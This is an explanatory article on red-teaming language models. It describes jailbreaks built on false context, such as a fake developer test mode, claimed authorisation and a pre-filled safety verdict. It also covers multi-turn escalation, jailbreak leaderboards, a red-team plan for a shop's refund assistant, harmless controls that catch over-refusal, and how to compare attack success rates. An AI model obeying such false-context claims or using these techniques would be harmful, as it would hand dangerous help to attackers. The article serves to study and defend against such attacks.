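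*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) shows how effective false context can be. In May 2026, the researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. They then tried three attacks that each gave the model false information about its situation.

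| False context | Success rate | Attacker's time | Parts of the prompt the attacker controls |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| The model is in a developer's test mode without restrictions | 100% | 15 minutes | User message |
| The user has a privileged identity and special authorisation | 99.6% | 45 minutes | User message and system prompt |
| The model has already rated the request as safe | 99.6% | 150 minutes | User message, system prompt and start of the reply |

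Someone had already published the test-mode attack on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new model without any changes. DeepSeek could have tested this attack before release, even though gaps in safety training are often hard to foresee. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Because the weights are public, DeepSeek can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

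A priority order gives only partial protection. With one, the shop's assistant can treat a customer's claim to be a manager as having no more authority than any other customer message. But anyone who rents a model directly can also write the system prompt, as the researchers did for the authorisation attack. The false claim then comes from a source the model is trained to trust. This is a reason to verify identity outside the conversation. GovAI's overview lists such access control among current safeguards, and the shop could apply it by checking its own records for the manager's approval.

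### Gradual escalation

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again in small steps, starting with a harmless question and moving towards the forbidden one. Each message may look acceptable on its own, and the model's earlier replies become part of the prompt. If those replies were cooperative, another cooperative reply is a natural continuation, as it is after an enthusiastic opening. Refusal weakens first, but obedience to instructions can weaken in the same way. A shop's chatbot that has made two small exceptions may be more likely to make a large one.

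Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), researchers at the networking and security company Cisco, tested eight open-weight models in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*. They found that attacks over several turns of conversation succeeded between about 26% and about 93% of the time, depending on the model. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco also got past the safeguards of major commercial chatbots within five turns, with success rates as high as 88%.

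These rates show that long conversations are dangerous but don't prove that escalation is the reason. A longer conversation also gives the attacker more chances and lets them adjust to each refusal. A fairer test would compare gradual escalation with an equal number of unrelated attempts at the same goal.

Developers can respond by monitoring accounts and by using classifiers that check the whole conversation instead of only the latest message. These measures may slow attackers without stopping them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. In every case the auditors' prompts triggered safeguards, such as refusals, removal of information or account suspensions. The auditors then used common bypass techniques and obtained a feasible attack plan from each service in under 12 hours. The information wasn't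 new, but the services assembled it much faster than a person could have.

### Uneven results and the problem of ranking them

Some models now resist most individual attempts to make them break their rules. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, covers 54 models for chemical and biological misuse. The attacks include single messages and longer conversations, and the company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. In results available in early December 2026, the chance that a model would break its rules within one attempt was as follows:

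| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gemini 4 Neon's rate is about four times Astra's on chemical misuse but only about twice Astra's on biological misuse. Gray Swan also sells testing to model developers, which it advertises in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, so it has a commercial interest in how people regard its results.

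FAR.AI's success rates of 98–100% across subject areas for DeepSeek-V4-Pro are not directly comparable with the figures in this table. DeepSeek's safeguards are clearly weak, since an old public prompt defeated them within a quarter of an hour, but the percentages measure different things. Gray Swan's figure is the chance that one attempt succeeds, which by itself is little guide to how an attacker would fare over a hundred attempts. FAR.AI first developed or found an effective attack and then measured the share of harmful requests on which it worked.

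A model can have a low average attack success rate and still be vulnerable to a text that works on every request. If an attacker sends 49 messages that fail and then finds such a text on the 50th, the success rate over those 50 messages is 2%, but from then on it is 100%. Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026 counted every user message as an attempt, including messages from people who never succeeded. About 4,500 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% succeeded, and only 1,179 participants had any success. The rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and any of these averages, including the highest, could conceal a reusable attack.

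How safe a model appears can depend heavily on which attacks are used to test it. Ubicloud gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 93.5 out of 100, where a higher score means better resistance, on a published jailbreak benchmark that uses two automated attack methods. Anyone reading only that score would think the model fairly safe. Tests also differ in the access they give the attacker. Two of FAR.AI's three attacks required control of the system prompt, which a customer typing into the shop's chat window doesn't have.

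One group of testers can also get different rankings from different methods. At Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models and got one ranking from 30,090 single prompts and another from 6,986 multi-turn attacks. FAR.AI compares four leading models by the estimated cost of breaking each one instead of by success rates. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts that cost more than a hundred times higher for some models than for others.

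Results can also go out of date even when a model's name stays the same. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, SecureBio (2026) found that one Anthropic model answered about 37% of harmless biology prompts in October and about 57% in early November. Most of the other models hardly changed. Comparing one model tested in May with another tested in November may therefore miss changes to either service.

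It also matters to the shop which rules a test covers. Gray Swan and FAR.AI measured how well models keep their makers' rules about weapons and other serious harms. A model could refuse every request that breaks those rules and still give the customer a refund for the coat.

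## How is a red-team test built?

Published red-team tests mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harms, so the shop has to build its own to find out whether its assistant will refund a worn coat. The quickest way is to ask a few colleagues to spend an afternoon trying to cheat the assistant. A more careful way is to write down first what they will try, how long they have and what counts as cheating. Stanford AIMS Lab calls this document a red-team test specification. It sets out the categories of attack, the minimum number of items in each, how difficult the items should be and how to judge a failure. A short version for the shop, with some practical matters added, could look like this:

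| Part | Refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Rules | Refund only faulty goods, or unused goods returned within 30 days. Pay no more than $200 without staff approval. Never give one customer's details to another. |
| Attackers | A customer with a chat window and one free evening; an outside seller who can edit a product page. Neither has seen the system prompt. |
| Attack goals | 40 in total, at least 10 per rule. Examples: a refund for a coat worn all winter; a $900 refund without approval; another customer's address. |
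| Sources of attacks | Ten shop employees, two experienced red-teamers and a program that rewords their best attempts. |
| Budget | Ten conversations per goal, each with up to eight customer messages. |
| Success | The test copy of the payment system records a forbidden refund, or the assistant reveals a correct detail about another customer. |
| Harmless controls | 40 legitimate requests that resemble the attacks. Examples: a refund for a coat that arrived torn; the customer's own delivery address. |
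| Records | Every message and verdict, with the date, model version, system prompt and settings. |

### Exploring before writing the specification

A specification can list only failures that someone has already thought of, but testers can find others through open exploration, trying whatever occurs to them. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* how Microsoft's red team connected a language model to speech software to see whether it could talk people into scams. They point out that ready-made safety datasets measure known harms, so those datasets are little help when a model gains a new ability.

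But people who are exploring tend to drift towards whatever is easy. If the shop's colleagues get 12 forbidden refunds in an afternoon, they may have found 12 weaknesses or the same one 12 times. They also won't know which parts of the refund policy nobody tried to break, and they can't repeat the same test when the shop changes its model. It makes sense to explore for a few days and then write a specification that includes what turned up.

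In practice, red-teaming has been much less orderly. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, mostly by AI companies. The exercises differed in purpose, threat model, staffing and what the organisers published. Some had a single round, while others used early findings to choose what to test next. All six found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but no company withheld its model as a result. The researchers warned that offering such a loosely defined activity as an answer to every safety concern came close to "security theater".

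People who work on red-teaming still disagree about what it is. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 of them. Twenty described it as a search through a vast space of possible prompts to find many different failures efficiently, while the other two described it as a classification task that detects harmful replies using labels fixed in advance. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study reflects academic research more than how AI companies test their products.

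### Rules, attackers and goals

A red team needs a clear rule before it can judge whether a model broke it. The shop's first rule leaves out how long customers have to report a fault and whether a loose button counts as one. If staff decide this only after reading the assistant's replies, they may be tempted to choose the answer that makes the assistant look good.

General-purpose chatbots raise harder cases. One practitioner whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Others were unsure whether reciting an Ed Sheeran song should count as a copyright violation. Feffer and colleagues found that 69 of the 104 papers dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, while only 19 dealt solely with harms that almost everyone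 would reject, such as leaking private information.

Researchers can avoid much of this work by reusing an existing dataset, as ten of the 22 practitioners did, but they inherit its definition of harm. One practitioner deleted 100 copyright prompts from a popular benchmark because he disagreed with the labels. Two others complained that the datasets they used contained many versions of the same few requests. Such repetition is a good reason to count attack goals separately from prompts, since a hundred ways of asking for the coat refund add only one goal to the shop's test.

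Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the damage that could occur and working backwards to how someone might cause it. Their threat models name the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. For example, a scammer might use prompt injection to make an AI email summariser display a malicious link, which the user then clicks. The actor can also be an ordinary user who causes a failure by accident. A customer who misremembers a delivery date could get an unearned refund, which costs the shop as much as a fraudulent one.

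Working backwards from the damage also shows which parts of the system to include in the test. In one operation, Microsoft's red team combined several weaknesses in a product to extract private user data. A test of the language model alone would have missed this attack. The shop's red team needs a test copy of the payment system and invented customer records, so that the assistant can actually pay a refund or disclose an address without hurting anyone.

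Each goal should be something the assistant must refuse however the customer asks. "A refund for an undamaged coat delivered 200 days ago" works because the order record shows that the customer isn't entitled to one. "A refund for a coat" is too broad, since some customers are entitled to one.

### People and programs that write attacks

Specialists usually get the most freedom. In the cases that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, specialists had few limits on time or computing power and sometimes got access to versions of a model without its safeguards. Two companies reported red-teaming that lasted six or seven months. Crowdworkers and visitors to live events spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and harms that took longer to provoke may have gone untested.

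Contests attract people whom a company wouldn't think to hire. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. When the platform opened in 2024, clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. The company relaunched it in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for prompt-injection attacks on AI agents. These attacks take more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. The company also runs private contests, in which vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards.

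Programs can produce far more attacks than people can. A language model can write them, as in DeepMind's 2022 work, or a program can transform seed prompts, such as attacks that people have already written, by rewording, translating or encoding them. If the program does this without using the target's replies, the attack is static. If it uses each reply to choose the next change, the attack is adaptive, which is usually more effective but takes more queries to the target.

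Microsoft's red team automates part of its work because it has too many products to test by hand. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple handwritten attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, and real attackers are more likely to use the handwritten ones. The shop's plan uses attacks from several sources for similar reasons. Its employees know where the refund policy is ambiguous, the two red-teamers know how models fail, and the program can check with little effort whether an attack still works when it is reworded.

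### Breadth, depth and budget

A red team with 50 hours of work available could have 50 people try many kinds of attack for an hour each, or have five experts spend ten hours each on one kind. Stanford AIMS Lab uses this example to show that breadth and depth serve different purposes. The first plan covers more of what attackers might do, while the second produces attacks difficult enough to distinguish between strong models, which will resist nearly everything someone comes up with in an hour.

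The effort needed to find a jailbreak has varied greatly between harms and models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an earlier talk from the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. A one-hour test would have found the weakness in the older models and missed it in the newer ones, although every model he discussed eventually failed.

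The shop can decide how much effort to put into testing by considering what an attacker would gain. Few people would spend ten hours trying to get a refund for one coat, which favours trying many attacks briefly over pursuing a few at length. But a customer who found a reliable trick could post it online for thousands of others, so the two experienced red-teamers should spend some of their time looking for one. At ten minutes per conversation, the planned 400 attack conversations would take about 67 hours.

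Attack success also depends on the length of each conversation. In the Cisco tests by Conley and Chang, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with a single prompt and 24.7% over several turns. For Gemini 3 Pro the rate rose from 18% to 73%, but for Amazon's Nova Lite it fell by 35 points. A single-prompt test can therefore understate or overstate a model's vulnerability, yet 19 of the 22 practitioners in the interview study worked only with single prompts. The shop allows eight messages because real customers argue. It also has to decide how to count ten conversations about the same goal, and that choice can change the success rate as much as the attacks do.

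### Scoring requests and replies separately

The data company Scale AI grades the severity of a model's failures by scoring the user's request separately from the model's reply. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, explain that graders judge the request before they read the reply. Otherwise the same request would look more malicious after a dangerous reply than after a harmless one.

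The graders then judge how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. Someone who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who gets working code only has to find a target. The two scores together determine whether a finding is medium, high or critical. For example, a working scanner that looks for security holes is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a victim.

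Graders score the whole conversation, because an attacker can split a forbidden job into harmless-looking pieces. They also disregard cover stories, such as a claim to be a professional security tester, and score what the user requested. Disregarding cover stories works for requests that are dangerous no matter who makes them, but it is harder when the answer should depend on who is asking, as with a request for a customer's address.

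In September 2026, Scale AI tested six models with 1,849 human-written prompts about cyber misuse. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, such as breaking into systems and stealing data, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An automated judge counted a reply as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, gave such replies to 44% of the prompts. All the closed models from leading developers stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%. Oathout and colleagues advise testing a model the way attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code. These figures come from single prompts, so they may understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

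The shop could use the same method to separate a $20 overpayment from more serious failures. It would be a critical failure if a customer said he wanted to find a former partner and the assistant gave him her address. Giving a customer the address of a neighbour who accepted his parcel breaks the same rule but is much less dangerous. A program can detect both failures by searching the reply for the address, but a human or automated judge has to rate their severity, and either can be wrong.

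### Harmless controls

Harmless controls are legitimate requests that resemble the attacks but that the assistant should grant, and they detect over-refusal. Without them, an assistant that answered every message with "Please contact our staff" would pass the red-team test perfectly, because it would never pay an unearned refund or reveal an address, but it would be useless to customers. Stanford AIMS Lab compares these controls to the healthy people in a trial of a diagnostic test, who show how often the test gives a false alarm.

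Some public datasets include both harmless and harmful prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless questions that sound dangerous with similar ones that are unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes a dataset with one group of harmless but sensitive prompts and another of toxic prompts. However, Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, notes that developers often test over-refusal separately from jailbreaks. If the two tests cover different topics, a model could do well on both while refusing all legitimate questions on the topics in the jailbreak test.

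Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that avoids this by using harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm. The index combines four public tests with a new one that applies common jailbreak techniques. The score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

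An assistant that refuses too much can still score well on a weighted average. Suppose the shop used an ordinary average and counted resistance to attacks twice as much as service to honest customers. An assistant that refused everything would score (2 × 100 + 0) / 3 = 67. An assistant that resisted 60% of attacks and helped 80% of honest customers would get the same score. The shop should therefore look at both rates as well as the combined score.

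The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. This makes scoring easier, but the index doesn't measure whether an assistant will reveal a customer's address. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services and open-weight models without separate safety filters. The scores therefore reflect any filters an attacker would encounter, as well as how well each developer trained its model.

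Good controls resemble the attacks in both format and topic, because a model may refuse a harmless request because of its format, as Claude v1.3 did with role-play. Scale AI writes four versions of a prompt for each topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. The shop could write four prompts in which a customer asks about the policy on coats, tries to return an unworn coat after a week, asks whether a worn coat qualifies, and finally demands a refund for a worn coat while insisting it is new. If the assistant refuses all four, it has probably learned to avoid the subject of coats.

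### Records

Small differences in setup can change the results substantially. In Cisco's tests, turning on reasoning lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks against Grok 4.1 Fast by 45 percentage points. A report that gave only the model's name and score would be of little use to anyone who used a different setting. Some attacks work once and fail the next time, so the red team should keep every reply, including those to unsuccessful attacks.

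Feffer and colleagues drew up a list of questions for red teams to answer before, during and after a test. The questions cover the model version and existing safeguards, the testers' expertise and incentives, the resources used, and who will fix the problems and check that the fixes work. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), a guide from a software-security organisation, makes fixing the problems the last of its eight phases and stresses that findings should be reproducible. If the shop changes its system prompt after the test, it needs to rerun the original attacks to see whether the change helped.

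Only half of the red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied released examples of the harmful behaviour they found. Publishing everything could help attackers, but none of the exercises reported its full cost either, which would have been safe to disclose and useful to anyone planning a similar test.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) applied most of these steps on a much larger scale. Their July 2026 tests for FAR.AI covered the flagship models of four companies. They imagined an attacker who wants help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, or cyber attacks, and who can message a model through its maker's paid API. The attacker is looking for a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of these five domains.

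The test had 360 attack goals, 72 in each domain. Half stated a harmful purpose openly, and the other half were technical requests that didn't mention a purpose but had little legitimate use. The researchers included the technical requests because an attacker can often make a request look innocent by leaving out the reason. A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro drafted the technical goals, and two outside experts reviewed each one. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial ones. But the four tested models labelled the goals as harmful, or blocked the question, in all but one of 1,440 cases.

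The researchers also sent every goal ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the 360 goals, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. The attacks therefore caused nearly all the later successes.

To build the attacks, the researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are ways of presenting the request, such as placing it inside a fictional document. Another 21 add something to the prompt, such as a persona, and 17 transform the text, for instance by encoding it. The remaining six are fixed follow-up messages. These techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random and had one experienced red-teamer choose another 500.

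Running 1,500 attacks on 360 goals and four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so the researchers tested in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight goals per domain and kept it for that model and domain if it worked on at least four. The remaining attacks then had to work on at least half of 24 new goals, and finally on at least 75% of all 72 goals in the domain. The first stage needed only 240,000 attempts. If each attempt is independent, an attack that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing that stage, compared with 0.5% for one that works 10% of the time.

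| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert's combinations were far more efficient. Against Grok, 77% of them were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Timm and colleagues found that both groups of attacks worked best against the same models and domains, and concluded that expertise made attacks on known weak points more effective but didn't reveal new ones. But the expert had to use the same 67 techniques, so they had little chance to discover a new kind of weakness.

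The average cost is the total spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok, this means the whole search cost about $3,700. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 were probably variations on the same idea. The researchers therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who screens attacks cheaply, confirms the promising ones and stops at the first success:

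cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before success × attempts per attack

This estimate allows for near-duplicates among the successful attacks. In the four domains other than biology, the estimated cost is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. In biology, it is above $14,200 for both models. The models ranked the same under every setting the researchers tried, but the dollar amounts changed considerably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, gives the average cost for Grok's cyber domain as $24, while the cost for the attacker who stops at the first success is $206.

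The announcement also says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok in every domain. The technical report contradicts this, since neither method found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. Random search found none for Gemini in biology either. One likely reason is that both companies' services blocked most plain biology requests before the model generated anything. The expert's attacks had produced ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 in biology, so Grok 4.5 was an improvement there, but it was no better in the other four domains.

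The leaderboard omits adaptive attacks, which can be especially effective against well-defended models but would have cost too much to run on this scale. The researchers didn't check whether the models' dangerous answers were accurate, and they tested the models only in conversation, not as agents that can use other software. The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The automated judge missed about 24% of the successful attacks in a human-labelled sample. FAR.AI describes the results as a minimum standard and doesn't certify the two undefeated models as secure.

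The test also had no harmless controls, since all 360 goals were harmful. Claude Fable 5's service blocked all the plain harmful requests in all five domains before the model could answer. That is an excellent result if the filter still lets through ordinary chemistry students' questions, but the leaderboard doesn't measure whether it does.

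## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Suppose the shop's red team runs 400 attack conversations, ten for each of 40 goals, and 20 of them end in a forbidden refund. These successes cover 10 of the goals. The team could report a success rate of 5%, the share of conversations that worked, or 25%, the share of goals it reached at least once. A software company then offers the shop a rival assistant and advertises an attack success rate of 8%. The shop can't tell whether the rival is safer until it knows what the 8% is a share of.

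*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper written at Microsoft, argues that researchers often compare attack success rates (ASRs) when they shouldn't. It sets out the conditions two ASRs must meet for the difference between them to be meaningful.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Suppose that in a clinical trial, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These percentages are exact for the patients in the trial, but doctors use them to estimate survival rates in a wider population that includes future patients. The true rate in that population is the estimand. Two-year survival on one treatment and three-year survival on the other are different estimands, so doctors would not compare them, however many patients took part.

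An ASR is also an estimate. Its estimand is the probability that attackers of a certain kind will reach a goal of a certain kind. To pin this down, Chouldechova and colleagues use a threat model with three parts:

- a success criterion, which settles whether a given reply counts as a success for a given goal;
- a distribution of goals, which describes what attackers want and how often they want it;
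- the conditions, such as the attacker's method, resources, information and access to the system.

A real test uses a judge to approximate the success criterion and a list of prompts to approximate the distribution of goals.

The distribution of goals can greatly change the success rate. Suppose 20 of the shop's 40 goals were refunds for ineligible goods, 10 were payments above the $200 limit and 10 were other customers' addresses. The red team reached nine of the refund goals, one of the payment goals and none of the address goals, or 25% overall. But if the shop expects 90% of attackers to want an ineligible refund, 8% an excessive payment and 2% an address, the expected rate is 0.90 × 45% + 0.08 × 10% + 0.02 × 0% = 41%. Both rates are correct, but the first is lower because the test deliberately gave extra weight to rare goals, which the red team seldom reached.

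According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two ASRs are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the two estimands would support the claim someone wants to make. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand. Precision alone guarantees neither condition. For example, a researcher could define a failure as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" and count such replies perfectly, but learn nothing about safety.

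A larger sample also wouldn't make the two rates comparable if the rival's 8% is a share of single messages. The shop tested only 40 goals, so its 25% has a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 40%. Testing 400 goals would narrow that interval, but the shop's rate would still be a share of goals.

### One attempt or the best of many

An attack success rate usually gives the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that worked. Anyone who tries each goal several times therefore needs a rule for combining the attempts. A one-shot rate measures success on a single attempt, while a best-of-K rate counts a goal as reached if any of K attempts succeeds. The shop's 5% is a one-shot rate, averaged over ten attempts per goal, and its 25% is a best-of-ten rate.

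If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of reaching each of a test's 100 goals on any one attempt. The one-shot ASR is 2%, but with 50 independent attempts per goal it rises to 1 − 0.98^50 = 64%. If instead the attacker always reaches two of the goals and never reaches the other 98, the ASR is 2% however often the attacker tries. Any other mix of goals that averages 2% would give an ASR between 2% and 64% after 50 independent attempts per goal.

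The shop's results lie between these extremes. If every goal had the same 5% chance of being reached in each conversation, the red team would have reached about 16 of the 40 goals with ten conversations per goal. It reached only 10, so some goals must be much easier than others.

Published comparisons have mixed the two ways of counting. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings controlling how a model samples its words. They reported that it had an ASR of 0.89 against Llama 2 13B Chat, a small open-weight model, compared with 0.31 for GCG, an older attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Huang's team tested Generation Exploitation by generating 392 answers to each request (eight at each of 49 settings) and using a scoring model to choose the most promising one.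 For GCG, Huang's team ran the search for 500 steps and then generated a single answer.

A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 can't show which attack is better. Generation Exploitation may still be stronger, but a fair test would give both methods the same number of attempts, for example by trying 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced during its search.

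Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment with 49 answers per request at every setting. The one-shot ASR stayed near 20% at almost all settings, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed, but raised the chances of many others from practically zero to slightly above it. The average therefore hardly changed while repeated attempts reached far more goals, which is also how the two imaginary tests with 100 goals differed.

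Repeating a request unaltered is a fairly effective attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 attempts per request, but tried the unaltered requests only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues put the same 160 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, the ASR was 0.83. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 on that model, and most scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The resampling also used an unusually high temperature of 2.0.

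*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment at a lower temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open-weight models. The researchers sent 50 plainly harmful requests to the same Llama model. Their main judge found no successes with one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request it found at least one success for half of the requests. One of the researchers also read the answers, without a formal scoring guide, and put the figure at about 42%.

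Llama 2 came out in 2023, so its percentages are a poor guide to how today's models behave, but the formula applies to any system that can answer the same prompt differently the second time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections got through that newer model's safeguards 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attack had the same 4.7% chance of success on each attempt, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The shortfall at a hundred attempts indicates that the model resists some attacks far more reliably than others.

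### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

Giving every attack the same budget makes a comparison fairer, but the ranking of the attacks can still depend on which budget the researchers choose.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attacks on several models and limited how many times each attack could query the target. One attack, TAP, uses a second language model to revise its prompts based on the target's answers, while another, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to the text and tries again. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had the higher success rate after five queries (60.5% to 43.5%), but Best-of-N had the higher rate after 100 (96.0% to 91.5%). *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes overtook a stronger one-shot attack by the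 15th attempt.

Which attack matters more depends on how many queries the attacker can make. A service that suspends accounts after a few suspicious messages should worry more about the attack with the higher success rate at five queries. For an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer, where nobody counts the queries, the success rate at 100 or 1,000 is more relevant. He and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole curve of success against budget instead of one point on it.

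One comparison of attacks counts queries to the target model because every attack needs them, anyone can count them, and commercial services restrict them. But attacks that use the same number of queries can differ in cost. The most successful attack in the comparison needed about four queries to the target on average, partly because it called a helper model many times to rewrite a request before sending it. Those extra calls might matter to someone who pays for each one, but not to someone with a cheap helper model.

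How an attack uses its attempts also matters. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, another small open model. An attack that places the request inside a fictional story reached 32% of the goals with one answer per goal. An attack that keeps rewording the request reached 64%, but it ran five separate searches and could use up to 25 answers per goal. When the researchers limited both attacks to five answers per goal, the story attack reached 66% and the rewording attack 16%. The limit also cut the rewording attack from five searches to one, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its fall came from having fewer searches and how much from having fewer answers.

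Most attacks also have settings that someone has to choose, such as which template to use and how many rounds of revision to allow. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one well-known attack on Mistral 7B with nine combinations of settings. The results support three quite different headlines:

| Way of combining the nine settings | Share of goals reached |
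|---|---:|
| Average over all settings | 39.7% |
| Best single setting | 69% |
| At least one setting works | 88% |

An attacker who picks a setting blindly can expect a success rate of about 40%, one who already knows the best setting can expect 69%, and one who tries them all can expect 88%. Part of the rise from 69% to 88% may come from the extra attempts. A second attack teaches the model a code and then sends the request in that code. Its three rates, over 36 settings, were 16%, 81% and 100%. Maple and colleagues want researchers to publish all three rates along with the result for each setting.

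The 69% also has a small upward bias if the researchers choose the best setting using the same goals on which they report its success rate, because the setting that scores highest tends to have benefited from chance. They can avoid this by choosing the setting on one group of goals and testing it on another. Chouldechova and colleagues list this among the choices that papers often leave unclear, and they found that papers also use terms inconsistently. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one variant reaches. In the paper that introduced GPTFuzzer, another jailbreak method, the same term means the success rate of the single best template. A "Top-1 ASR" for the attack on Mistral could therefore be either 88% or 69%.

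### Why the success rate keeps creeping up

For a single goal, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks very quickly. It is (1 − p)^K, so each further attempt multiplies it by the same factor. One might expect the ASR for a whole test to approach 100% just as quickly, but researchers who made thousands of attempts at each goal found that it usually rises much more slowly. It tends to follow a power law:

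−log(ASR after K attempts) ≈ a × K^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. When the ASR is high, the left side is nearly equal to the share of goals the attacker hasn't reached. Under a power law, making ten times as many attempts always divides the left side by 10^b.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the failure rate falls quickly for each goal but slowly on average as attempts increase. After K attempts, an attacker has probably reached all the goals whose chance of success per attempt is well above 1/K, so the remaining goals are mostly those with a chance below about 1/K. The average failure rate therefore depends on how many very difficult goals the test contains, and it follows a power law when the share of goals with a chance below 1/K shrinks in proportion to K^(−b).

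A simple case shows the effect. Suppose the goals' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share still unreached after K attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^K dp = 1 / (K + 1)

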